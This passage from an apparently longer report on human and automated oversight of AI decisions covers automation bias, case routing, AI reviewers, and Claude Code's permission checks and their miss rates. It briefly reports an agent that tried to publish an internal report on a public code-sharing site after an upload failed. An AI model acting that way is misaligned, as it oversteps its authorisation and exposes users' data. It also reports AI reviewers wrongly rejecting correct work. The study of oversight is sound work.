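Some evidence from programming supports the other side. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each transcript, inferred the user's occupation and judged whether the user had succeeded. A session counted as a "verified success" only if the transcript also contained firm evidence, such as passed tests or the user's explicit confirmation.

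In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, and everyone else 29%. By a looser standard that includes partial success, the figures were 89% and 88%. If people needed to know how to program to direct a coding agent, the gap should have been much larger.

Knowledge of the task mattered more. The same kind of AI analysis rated how well each user understood what they were asking for. An accountant who had never used the programming language Python could count as an expert by specifying exactly which rules a script should follow and noticing a case it handled wrongly. After adjusting for the type and value of the work, Anthropic found verified success in 15% of sessions with novices and 28% to 33% of sessions with users who had at least intermediate knowledge. Among sessions that ran into trouble, the success rate was 4% for novices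 and 15% for experts. Novices also gave up on 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

Anthropic sells the product, and its measurements have weaknesses. The AI rated expertise partly on what people asked the agent to verify and success partly on passed tests, so the two ratings overlap somewhat. Occupation is also a poor guide to training, because many scientists and financial analysts write programs. Most importantly for oversight, nobody checked whether the finished programs worked later. A script can pass its tests and still expose customers' data, and a user who can't read the code is unlikely to notice.

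Programs are also easier to check than many business decisions, because the user can run them and look at the result. The accountant can compare the script's output with last month's accounts. A committee that receives a market analysis has no equivalent test, so a person who directs a programming agent well may not be able to judge an agent's strategic advice.

These results narrow down which skill a company needs to keep. The lender's future reviewers may not need to know how to build a credit model, but they would still need to recognise a sound loan. People have usually learned to do that by deciding the routine applications that the system now handles.

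## What makes reviewers catch more

Even skilled reviewers miss errors when they see the machine's answer first, when errors are rare, or when checking doesn't seem worth the effort. A company can change the order of the work, the screen, the incentives or the mix of cases, but most of these changes also affect how often reviewers reverse correct decisions.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

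"Cognitive forcing", a remedy for anchoring and automation bias, adds a step that makes people think before they can accept a machine's answer. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps with 199 online participants, who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In one version, people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion; in another, they had to click to see it; and in the third, they waited 30 seconds for it. In the comparison versions, the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately.

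| Right ingredient chosen | No AI | AI's suggestion shown at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals the AI got right (implied by the other rows) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The forcing steps more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people corrected, though people without any AI did far better on the same meals. The three steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than the other two.

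Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that forcing lowered people's accuracy on the meals the AI got right by about five percentage points. This is a rough estimate, but a loss of that size matters a great deal for a company with an accurate system. A 19-point gain on the machine's errors and a 5-point loss on its right answers cancel out when the machine is wrong about 21% of the time. At the invented lender, where 500 of 10,000 decisions are wrong, the same changes would correct 95 more errors and spoil 475 more good decisions.

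A small test with professionals had similar results. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers immediately, and eight made a provisional diagnosis before seeing them. On findings about which experts usually agree, those who diagnosed first were right more often when the AI was wrong (66% versus 62%) and less often when it was right (94% versus 96%). With so few radiologists, either difference could be due to chance.

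The radiologists who diagnosed first took no measurable extra time, but they changed only 5% of the diagnoses that conflicted with the AI's. They called the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. A company that has its reviewers decide first may therefore get something close to their unaided decisions, which is an improvement only if those decisions are good.

Other tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias in psychiatric assessments of violence risk, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports better results from a forced pause used only when a user's trust in the AI was high, which also takes less time than delaying everyone.

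People who review AI agents' work often have to check a plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI proposed a plan and a draft. Asking people to identify the plan's unstated assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to their mental load. Users found it more helpful to consider what would happen if a step changed, so reviewers' preferences are evidently a poor guide to which prompt a company should choose. The researchers also warn that using both prompts may be ineffective or even harmful.

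### Keeping the two answers apart

A company can also withhold the machine's answer from the reviewer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose that a person and an AI decide separately, and that a second person breaks the tie when the two disagree. They simulated this by recombining more than 41,000 decisions from ten existing datasets, including skin cancer diagnoses and fake hotel reviews. In the simulation, this method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice.

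The gain came from cases where the AI was right and the first person was wrong. People who received correct advice that contradicted them adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas an independent tie-breaker agreed with the AI in 71% of such cases. But when the AI was wrong, the tie-breaking method was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice. The AI was right 77% of the time across the datasets, so the gains outweighed the losses.

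That makes it an odd choice for a company mainly worried about missed errors, and its value depends heavily on the reviewers' own skill. If the lender's reviewers are right 80% of the time on their own and everyone's errors are independent, the method would leave 5.6% of decisions wrong, which is worse than the machine's 5%. If the reviewers are right 90% of the time, it would leave 1.9% wrong and take about 11,400 reviews a month, because 14% of files would need a tie-breaker. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, between 22% and 49% of cases needed one.

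### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Explanations can make a machine's wrong answer more persuasive, even though they are meant to help reviewers see why the machine reached it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. In the meal experiment, the comparison groups all saw explanations but corrected only 8% of the AI's errors.

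Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found an exception in five studies with 731 people. According to *AI Watchdog*'s summary, explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking took less effort than doing the task without help. This fits the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against its likely benefit. On this view, an explanation has to make checking easier, not just sound reasonable, to change that choice.

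*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes tasks in which an explanation could plausibly help people catch an AI's mistakes. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on the AI's wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. The researchers had expected partial explanations to make people think. But someone who sees the whole path through a network can add up the distances, so hiding part of it may also make the suggestion harder to check.

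The evidence on explanations is discouraging for work that is harder to check. Berger and colleagues note that explanations gave expert dermatologists no advantage over plain AI advice. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles that language models play in decisions, cites research by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led users to overestimate how accurate a model's answers were. However, *Adjust for Trust* found benefits from giving people reasons for the AI's answer when their trust was low and reasons against it when their trust was high.

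At the lender, a paragraph about "insufficient repayment capacity" would give a reviewer little to check. A link from the income figure to the relevant line of the payslip would let the reviewer spot a misread $4,200 in seconds, but it wouldn't help them catch a bad prediction of default.

### Accountability, training and warnings

Reviewers who could find an error but don't look may need a better reason to look. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. By contrast, a manager who asks only about files per hour gives reviewers a reason to look less.

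Responsibility can also have little effect when several people share it. *Human in the loop needs attention in the loop*, an article by a practitioner who has redesigned review processes, cites a 2018 experiment by Cymek on monitoring automation. Pairs who received no individual feedback detected fewer failures than people working alone. Assigning two reviewers to each loan file might double the cost and lower the catch rate, unless the lender records what each person did.

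Paying people for accuracy seems to help somewhat. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could decline to answer. Access to AI advice almost eliminated their willingness to do so, although the advice was usually wrong. When accuracy earned money, people asked for advice less often, declined somewhat more often and answered more accurately, but the AI still had a large effect. The bonus that Beck and colleagues offered for checking emissions figures had no effect, perhaps because only the best tenth of participants could win it.

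The evidence on training is mixed and comes mostly from studies that did not involve AI. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals who learned about common errors of judgement made fewer mistakes, but the test cases targeted those same errors. Similar training did not reduce diagnostic errors among medical students in another study. A short course might help loan reviewers with the mistakes it covers, but the lender has little reason to expect it to make them more vigilant in general.

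Warnings are the easiest remedy to implement, but probably the weakest. The students in the flight simulator knew that their aid could fail, and the European professionals knew that their AI might discriminate, but both groups were still influenced by these systems.

### Planting known errors

Seeded errors address another reason reviewers miss mistakes, which is that their attention falls when almost everything is right. Airport security software projects pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then tells the screener that the threat was fake. Screeners see targets more often and get prompt feedback, and managers can measure how many threats each person finds.

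The case for regularly planting errors among an AI's decisions rests mostly on analogy. Beck and colleagues used planted errors to measure reviewers of emissions figures, and Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe did so with mammograms, but those experiments did not test whether a regular supply of planted errors makes people better at reviewing an AI's real decisions. If the rarity of errors mainly raises people's threshold for objecting, as Caruso and colleagues found, planting errors should lower it again. Reviewers would then catch more errors but also reverse more correct decisions.

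Changing what reviewers expect takes a considerable amount of seeding. If the lender's system were wrong in 1% of 10,000 cases, it would take 1,000 seeded files to make 10% of the decisions reviewers see wrong. At five minutes each, reviewing those files would take about 83 hours a month and cost about $3,300.

Seeding errors to measure the catch rate is cheaper. With 200 seeded errors a month, costing about $670 in reviewers' time, the lender could estimate a catch rate of 60% to within about seven percentage points. Each of five reviewers would see only 40 of them, so individual catch rates would be accurate only to within about 15 points. To measure wrongful overrides, the lender would also need to plant difficult but correct decisions.

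These estimates are reliable only to the extent that planted errors resemble real ones. If the lender keeps planting misread incomes, reviewers may become expert at finding them and still miss a new kind of fraud. The lender should use invented or past applications and remove them before any decision takes effect, so that the test doesn't harm real applicants.

### Giving people only the uncertain cases

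The remedies so far try to improve how people check the cases the machine sends them. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, ask instead which cases people should see. Their method starts with an AI that gives each statement a probability x of being true. These probabilities must be calibrated, so that about 80% of the statements rated 80% likely are true.

If the machine decides alone, it picks the likelier answer and is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. V(x) is the share of statements people judge correctly when they see the probability x. The rule is then

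let the machine decide if V(x) < max(x, 1 − x), and otherwise ask a person

To apply the rule, the company would only need to know how often people are right at a given x, not whether their mistakes come from inattention, distrust of the AI or overconfidence.

To estimate V, the researchers asked 1,501 online participants to check 30 statements each from a database built from Wikipedia. Participants could search the web and earned more for accurate answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no internet access, estimated the chance that each statement was true. When its estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than they would have by accepting its answer.

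The researchers then tried several arrangements with new participants, who checked 40 statements each.

| Who decides | Right answers | Reviewer's time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, who see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | none |
| AI where confident, people elsewhere without its probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
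| AI where confident, people elsewhere with its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

(The times average over all statements, including those that nobody reviewed.)

Dividing the cases between people and the AI beat giving people the AI's help on every case by 2.6 percentage points and took less than half the time. Once the cases were divided, showing people the AI's probability added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. A lender could hide the system's recommendation on escalated files to remove a source of anchoring, with little apparent loss.

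Training would have to be very effective to match this. The researchers estimate that people who combined their own information with the AI's perfectly would have gained 2.2 points, 1.7 of them from removing overconfidence in their own judgement. True statements made up 29% of those that participants called definitely false. The radiologists in an earlier experiment mostly had the opposite problem and gave the AI too little weight, so one course wouldn't suit both groups. In an interview with Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Moehring suggests training people to reason about probabilities but calls it "a hard task".

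The benefit of human judgement shrinks as the AI improves. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that benefit for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had internet access and classified 86.4% of statements correctly on its own. The best division of cases between Sol and people would send 13.9% to people and raise accuracy by only about 0.4 points, or roughly 35 human checks for each error avoided. If people decided every case with Sol's help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These are projections from the earlier participants' behaviour, and they may understate Sol's accuracy, because the answer key was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers checked.

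A loan office would find the rule harder to apply because, without repayment records for refused applicants, it can't tell whether the system's probabilities for them are calibrated. The system can also be confidently wrong about something new, such as an unfamiliar kind of forgery, and a rule based on its confidence would keep those files from reviewers. The lender would therefore also need people to review a random sample of the confident decisions.

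### The Swedish mammography trial

The largest success in dividing work between people and AI comes from breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to that procedure or to one in which AI gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious areas. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that one radiologist read examinations with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

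Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, after screening missed them.

| | Two radiologists | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 73.8% | 80.5% |
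| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. This is a rare result in which people caught more, raised no more false alarms and spent less time. The fall in interval cancers from 93 to 82 could be due to chance, but the trial achieved its main aim of showing that the AI procedure was not substantially worse.

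The share of cancers detected rose by a statistically significant amount, mostly because screening found more cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women instead of 5.0). Some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm, but two findings make this less likely to explain the rise. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive, and Gommers and colleagues found the improvement only for invasive cancers, which have spread into surrounding tissue.

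MASAI doesn't support letting the machine decide confident cases alone, because a radiologist still read every examination. The trial compared two human readers with AI plus one or two human readers. The AI both sorted the examinations and marked the images, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from each.

A good reason to keep that single reader is that radiologists would miss cancers they can find if they skipped every exam scored below 10, the AI's highest score. In Norwegian screening data, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that the AI version used in MASAI gave a 10 to 87.1% of the cancers detected at screening. The other 12.9% scored lower, as did 55% of interval cancers. A newer version gave a 10 to 93.5% of the detected cancers but did no better with interval cancers.

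### A second AI as reviewer

An AI reviewer doesn't get bored and can read every file for much less than $3.33, but it may share the first machine's errors and can object too often. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested five AI models as reviewers on 19 tasks built from restaurant reviews. In each task, an assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several requirements, such as price and good service. The recommendation either met them all or broke exactly one, and the reviewer could always see the evidence of the error.

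The researchers varied the "trace", an account of the steps that the assistant had supposedly taken. Some versions had no trace, while the most elaborate ones described checking each requirement and verifying the result. Across 4,551 judgements, the AI reviewers caught 99% to 100% of errors regardless of the trace. But they wrongly rejected 39% of correct recommendations without a trace and 60% with a detailed one.

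The worst model went from rejecting 58% of correct work to rejecting 96%, and it was almost exactly as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it rightly accepted one. Two Anthropic models changed much less, though they still rejected between 22% and 37% of correct work. The models' stated reasons suggest that they rejected many recommendations because they couldn't tell which restaurant a piece of evidence described. Labelling each piece with the restaurant's name reduced wrongful rejections by up to 32 percentage points. Even with the labels, elaborate traces made three of the five models more suspicious.

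When the evidence had no labels and the reviewers had no trace, they missed 1.4% of errors. A detailed trace eliminated those misses but raised the rate of wrongful rejections by 21 percentage points. Chen and colleagues calculate that, if half of all recommendations are wrong, the trace is worthwhile only if a missed error costs about 15 times as much as a wrongful rejection. At the lender, where one decision in 20 is wrong, a missed error would have to cost about 285 times as much.

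An AI with these habits shouldn't make the final decision, but it could select files for people to review. One smaller model, Google's Gemma 3, wrongly rejected only 5% of correct recommendations when the evidence had labels and no trace. That figure comes from about 57 judgements and very simple errors, so a lender would have to test the model on its own files. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a similar arrangement in medicine. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI could send a suspicious case to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

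The choice of reviewing model matters too. In Epoch AI's trial, models preferred their own output to better human work, and Chen and colleagues list this self-preference among the known biases of AI judges. A lender would do well to use a reviewer from a different developer, give it the documents instead of the first system's account of its reasoning, and not tell it which answers came from a machine. These steps don't guarantee that the reviewer's errors will be independent of the first system's.

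### Two changes at the lender

The lender would reduce wrongful overrides most by no longer sending reviewers the system's high-confidence decisions. Suppose again that reviewers catch 60% of the errors they see and reverse 4% of correct decisions, and that the 15% of files still sent to them contain 300 of the system's 500 errors. Reviewers would then reverse 48 correct decisions a month instead of 380.

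They would also miss all 200 errors in the other files, so the second change is to have another AI compare each figure in those files with its source document. Suppose half of the 200 errors are visible in the documents, and the AI flags all of those plus 5% of the correct decisions. People would then have 515 more files to review.

| Arrangement | Reviews a month | Staff cost | Errors corrected | Right decisions reversed | Wrong decisions left |
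|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | $0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| People review everything | 10,000 | $33,300 | 300 | 380 | 580 |
| People review escalated files | 1,500 | $5,000 | 180 | 48 | 368 |
| People review escalated and AI-flagged files | 2,015 | $6,700 | 240 | 65 | 325 |

Together, the two changes remove 255 wrong decisions and four-fifths of the staff cost, not counting the price of the software. But the catch rate falls from 60% to 48%. If each missed error costs the lender $5,000 and each wrongful override costs $500, reviewing everything is still better by about $116,000 a month.

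That advantage depends on reviewers catching 60% of errors while reading 10,000 files that are nearly all correct. If they catch only 55%, the advantage disappears. With 200 seeded errors a month, the lender would need seven or eight months to tell those two rates apart.

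## Overseeing plans, limits and results instead of single decisions

The fourth premise of the argument for strategic oversight is that people who no longer check single decisions can still notice and correct errors. They could approve an agent's plan before it starts, set limits on what it may do, examine a sample of its decisions or judge its overall results. Automatic limits are probably the most likely to work, because they don't depend on anyone paying attention, but they stop only the kinds of error that someone anticipated. Samples and results can reveal other errors, though often late and only to people who can recognize a wrong decision.

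### Approving a plan instead of each step

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user to approve single actions, such as running a command, or a plan for a whole task. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans.

People evidently engage more with plans than with permission requests, perhaps because there are fewer plans. Five minutes is enough to read a short plan, but spread over 50 permission requests it leaves six seconds for each. Users who ask for a plan probably also intend to read it, while a permission request interrupts other work.

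But users may reject a sound plan because they prefer another method, or because reading it made them realise they wanted something different. If one plan in ten contained a mistake and users rejected every one of those, 29 of every 39 rejections would still be of plans without a mistake. Anthropic doesn't report how many faulty plans users approved, so the share of faulty plans that users caught is unknown.

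Anthropic tested human review of single commands in a coding study, for which a research firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it, though the command never ran. 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped it. The study also tested an automatic check, in which an AI model examines each action before the agent carries it out. It stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which fits the decline in attention seen in other long, repetitive tasks. The automatic check did equally well throughout.

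Anthropic sells the product and published these figures to explain why it was making the automatic check the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose if a command destroyed something. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not for what. The experiment also doesn't show how often they stopped harmless commands.

Records of real use also favor the automatic check over manual approval. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety software had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Many users have stopped using manual approval altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched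 off.

The testers added little to the automatic check, which weakens the case for keeping both. They stopped 15% of the dangerous commands that the software also stopped, but only 5% (6 of 116) of those it let through. If their misses had been independent of the software's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116. The dangerous commands that the software missed seem to have looked harmless to people too.

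The study gives good reason to replace step-by-step human approval with a better check, but it doesn't show that approving the plan would be enough. Some of the mistakes that Anthropic describes from its own use began with a reasonable task. In one case, a reviewer would have had no reason to object to the original plan, but after failing to upload a report to an internal drive, the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site.

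Vague instructions can also lead the automatic check to make mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up some code hasn't agreed to let it overwrite colleagues' work, but such a broad request can be misread as permission. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

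### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users of Claude Code approve individual actions less often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

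This is plausible, but the product's design explains part of the pattern. Users who have approved everything in advance can stop the agent only by interrupting it, while those asked to approve each action can refuse. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and people who distrust the agent may give up before their 750th session.

An interruption isn't necessarily a caught error either. Anthropic had an AI model sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they had enough help to continue alone. The data don't include the number of errors that passed without an interruption, so they can't show whether experienced users catch more.

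These users were also much closer to the work than a credit committee would be. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, so the users were monitoring rather than providing strategic oversight. Unlike a loan, software can be tested before it is released, which Anthropic says makes it unusually easy to supervise.

### What Knight Capital's limits failed to stop

People set limits by deciding in advance what a system must not do. A spending cap halts the system once it has committed a certain sum. A stop rule hands control to a person after a warning sign. Claude Code does this when the automatic check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in one session. People can also let an agent act alone only where someone can undo the action. The invented lender's agent, for example, could move duplicate applications to an archive for 30 days instead of deleting them.

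Asking people to approve only irreversible actions could save a lot of work. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled actions by agents built on its models were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A company with the same mix would need 80 approvals for every 10,000 actions. But an AI model made those classifications, and about half of the actions were in software engineering. A lender that pays out money would probably have a larger share of irreversible actions. An archive also helps only if someone notices within 30 days that a live application is missing.

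The American stockbroker Knight Capital had a limit that could have contained its losses on 1 August 2012, but nothing enforced it. The firm lost more than $460 million that day through a fault in the non-AI program that sent its customers' orders to stock exchanges. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and that morning's orders activated an old function still on it. The function no longer detected when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

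The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes in detail what people at Knight could see.

| Time | What staff could see | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| From 8:01 a.m. | 97 automatic emails that named the program and an error | Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them |
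| 9:30 a.m., when the market opened | A large and growing position in one account | Trading continued, although the account had a limit of $2 million |
| The next 45 minutes | A monitoring screen that lagged behind heavy trading and didn't display the limits | Technicians looked for the cause while the program kept trading |
| During the repair | The new code on seven servers that were working correctly | Staff removed it, and those servers began making the same error |

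Senior staff therefore saw the problem almost as soon as trading began, but they couldn't quickly tell what it was. The account held positions from several sources, the screen raised no alarm, and Knight had no procedure for deciding when technicians should disconnect a faulty system. A strategic overseer with a good view of the totals would have had much the same difficulty.

Only software could have enforced the limit in time. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, so if they had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in under a second, too fast for even a more vigilant person to stop them. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group. The SEC also points to a simpler control, comparing the orders leaving the program with those entering it.

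Knight's staff had also missed the danger in their periodic reviews. They had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, without asking what would happen if this program malfunctioned. In October 2011, the company had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data by mistake, and it had responded by fixing that particular problem. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

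An automatic cap protects well against a system that does far too much, but it doesn't catch bad decisions made at a normal pace. Suppose the lender receives 500 applications a day and approves 300 loans averaging $10,000, or $3 million in all. If a fault made the system approve everyone, a cap of $4 million a day would stop it after the 400th loan. If the system instead approved the wrong 300 people, it would pay out the usual $3 million and never reach the cap.

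### Zillow and the wait for resale prices

The property website Zillow began buying houses in 2018 to renovate and resell at a profit, using pricing algorithms to help decide what to offer. In November 2021, Zillow (2021) announced that it was closing the programme and cutting about a quarter of its workforce. It had written down the value of its houses by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. It expected to lose at least another $240 million in the next quarter. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said house prices had proved far less predictable than the company had anticipated.

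Zillow's leaders could see immediately what the company paid for each house, but they had to wait months for a resale to show whether the price had been right. *Brief in Opposition* (Berman, Matt and colleagues, 2026), a court filing for investors who sued the company, quotes Barton as saying that the business had to forecast prices three to six months ahead. Michigan Public (2021) reports that Zillow bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032. At that rate, a company would buy about 9,700 to 19,400 houses while waiting three to six months for its first results.

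A cap on unsold houses could have reduced the loss even without better forecasts. The $304 million comes to about $31,000 for each house Zillow bought that quarter, so buying 3,000 fewer might have saved more than $90 million. But a cap would have conflicted with the company's plans for growth. According to the investors, Zillow aimed to buy 5,000 houses a month.

The algorithm may not have caused most of the overpayment. *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2024) summarises the investors' complaint, which alleges that managers raised the algorithm's offers by up to 7% to catch up with competitors. Purchases then more than doubled in one quarter. The investors also allege that Zillow cut contractors' rates and the amount of work it gave them, and that many contractors therefore turned down jobs, leaving a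 backlog of unrenovated houses.

No court has found these allegations to be true. Zillow's lawyers denied securities fraud and said the company had disclosed the risks of a business that didn't work out, according to KSL's *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*. Zillow agreed in October 2026 to pay $212.5 million to settle the case (Corso, 2026, *Zillow To Pay $212M To Exit Investors' Home-Flipping Suit*).

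If the investors are right, the people overseeing the system as a whole made its decisions worse across thousands of houses at once, which does much more damage than a case reviewer overpaying for one house.

The jump in purchases was also easy to misread. It could have meant that Zillow's offers had become more accurate or too generous, since sellers accept generous offers more readily. Zillow told investors in August 2021 that better pricing models were part of the reason. Independent valuations of a few hundred houses might have shown whether the offers were too high.

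### Checking a random sample

Checking a sample costs much less than checking everything, and it doesn't require waiting for a loan to default or a house to sell. Suppose a share p of a system's decisions is wrong, and examiners recognise a share r of the errors they see. The chance that they find at least one error in n random cases is

1 − (1 − p·r)ⁿ

If 0.5% of decisions are wrong, examiners who recognise every error need to check 598 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The number rises quickly when examiners miss errors.

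| Share of errors recognised | Cases needed | Cost at $3.33 a case |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 598 | $2,000 |
| 60% | 998 | $3,300 |
| 30% | 1,996 | $6,700 |
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment | 4,404 | $14,700 |

Sampling therefore still depends on people who can judge individual cases, a skill that staff may lose when they stop deciding cases. Examiners who miss errors also make a system look better than it is. If examiners recognise every error and find none in 598 cases, the error rate is probably below 0.5%. If they recognise only 60% of errors, the same result means the rate is probably below about 0.8%. The lender could check how well examiners recognise errors by planting known ones in the sample.

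Reviewing a sample lets the lender give each file more attention. At half an hour each, 598 files would cost about $12,000, compared with $33,300 for five-minute reviews of all 10,000. Examiners would have time to call employers and could decide each case before seeing the system's answer. This avoids some of the conditions that make ordinary reviewers miss errors.

But a sample mostly helps future applicants. At an error rate of 0.5%, the system makes 50 wrong decisions a month, and a sample of 598 would contain about three of them. The other 47 would stand unless the lender found a pattern in those three that it could search for. Random sampling is also unlikely to catch very rare disasters. If one decision in 10,000 is disastrous, the lender would have to review about 30,000 cases, all its decisions for three months, to have a 95% chance of finding one. The lender would do better to examine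 every very large loan and sample the rest.

A company can also start with full review and reduce it in stages. For example, an AI might issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A physician could approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then check a weekly sample.

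These numbers seem reasonable for a low-risk treatment but too small for a dangerous one. Suppose each patient gets one prescription and the physician recognises every error. If the first 100 patients reveal none, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without an error, that upper limit falls to 0.6%. If the physician recognises only 60% of errors, the limits rise to about 5% and 1%.

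The weekly sample might also be slow to reveal a new fault. If it contained 20 prescriptions and the error rate rose to 0.5%, it would take about 30 weeks for the physician to have a 95% chance of seeing an error. A company using this approach would have good reason to return to full review after each major software change.

### Late, missing and selective results

Results seldom show quickly which decisions were wrong, so sampling is usually necessary. Suppose an update to the lender's system raises the default rate on its 6,000 monthly loans from 4% to 5%, which means 60 more defaults for each month of lending. If the defaults take a year to appear, the lender will by then have made enough of these loans to cause 720 additional defaults. At $5,000 per default, the delay would cost $3.6 million. Missed first payments would provide an earlier but less reliable warning.

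A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid, so a system could refuse 500 creditworthy self-employed applicants every month without raising the default rate. A credit committee that judged the system by its defaults might think it was working well. To check for such errors, the lender could lend $1,000 each to 100 refused applicants chosen at random. If 80 repaid, it would lose at most $20,000 and would know the repayment rate among refused applicants to within about eight percentage points.

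A total can also hide a serious problem in a small group. Suppose 120 of the 6,000 monthly borrowers belong to a group whose default rate rises from 4% to 14%. This adds 12 defaults to the usual 240, but the total often varies by 15 or more by chance. Anyone who looked at the group separately would find about 17 defaults instead of 5, but they would first need a reason to look, which they might get from reading several of the files.

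Results are selective when a system's decisions influence which outcomes people see. The system can then appear right because people acted on its output.

### Doctors who saw the outcomes and missed the error

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors could learn that an AI was wrong by seeing patients' outcomes. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new treatment and half as less sensitive, but the labels meant nothing. The doctors decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. At the end, they rated the treatment's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

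In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, the treatment raised the chance of recovery from 20% to 70% in both groups. In the second, with 118 doctors, it had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The researchers defined the correct rating as the recovery rate with treatment minus the rate without it.

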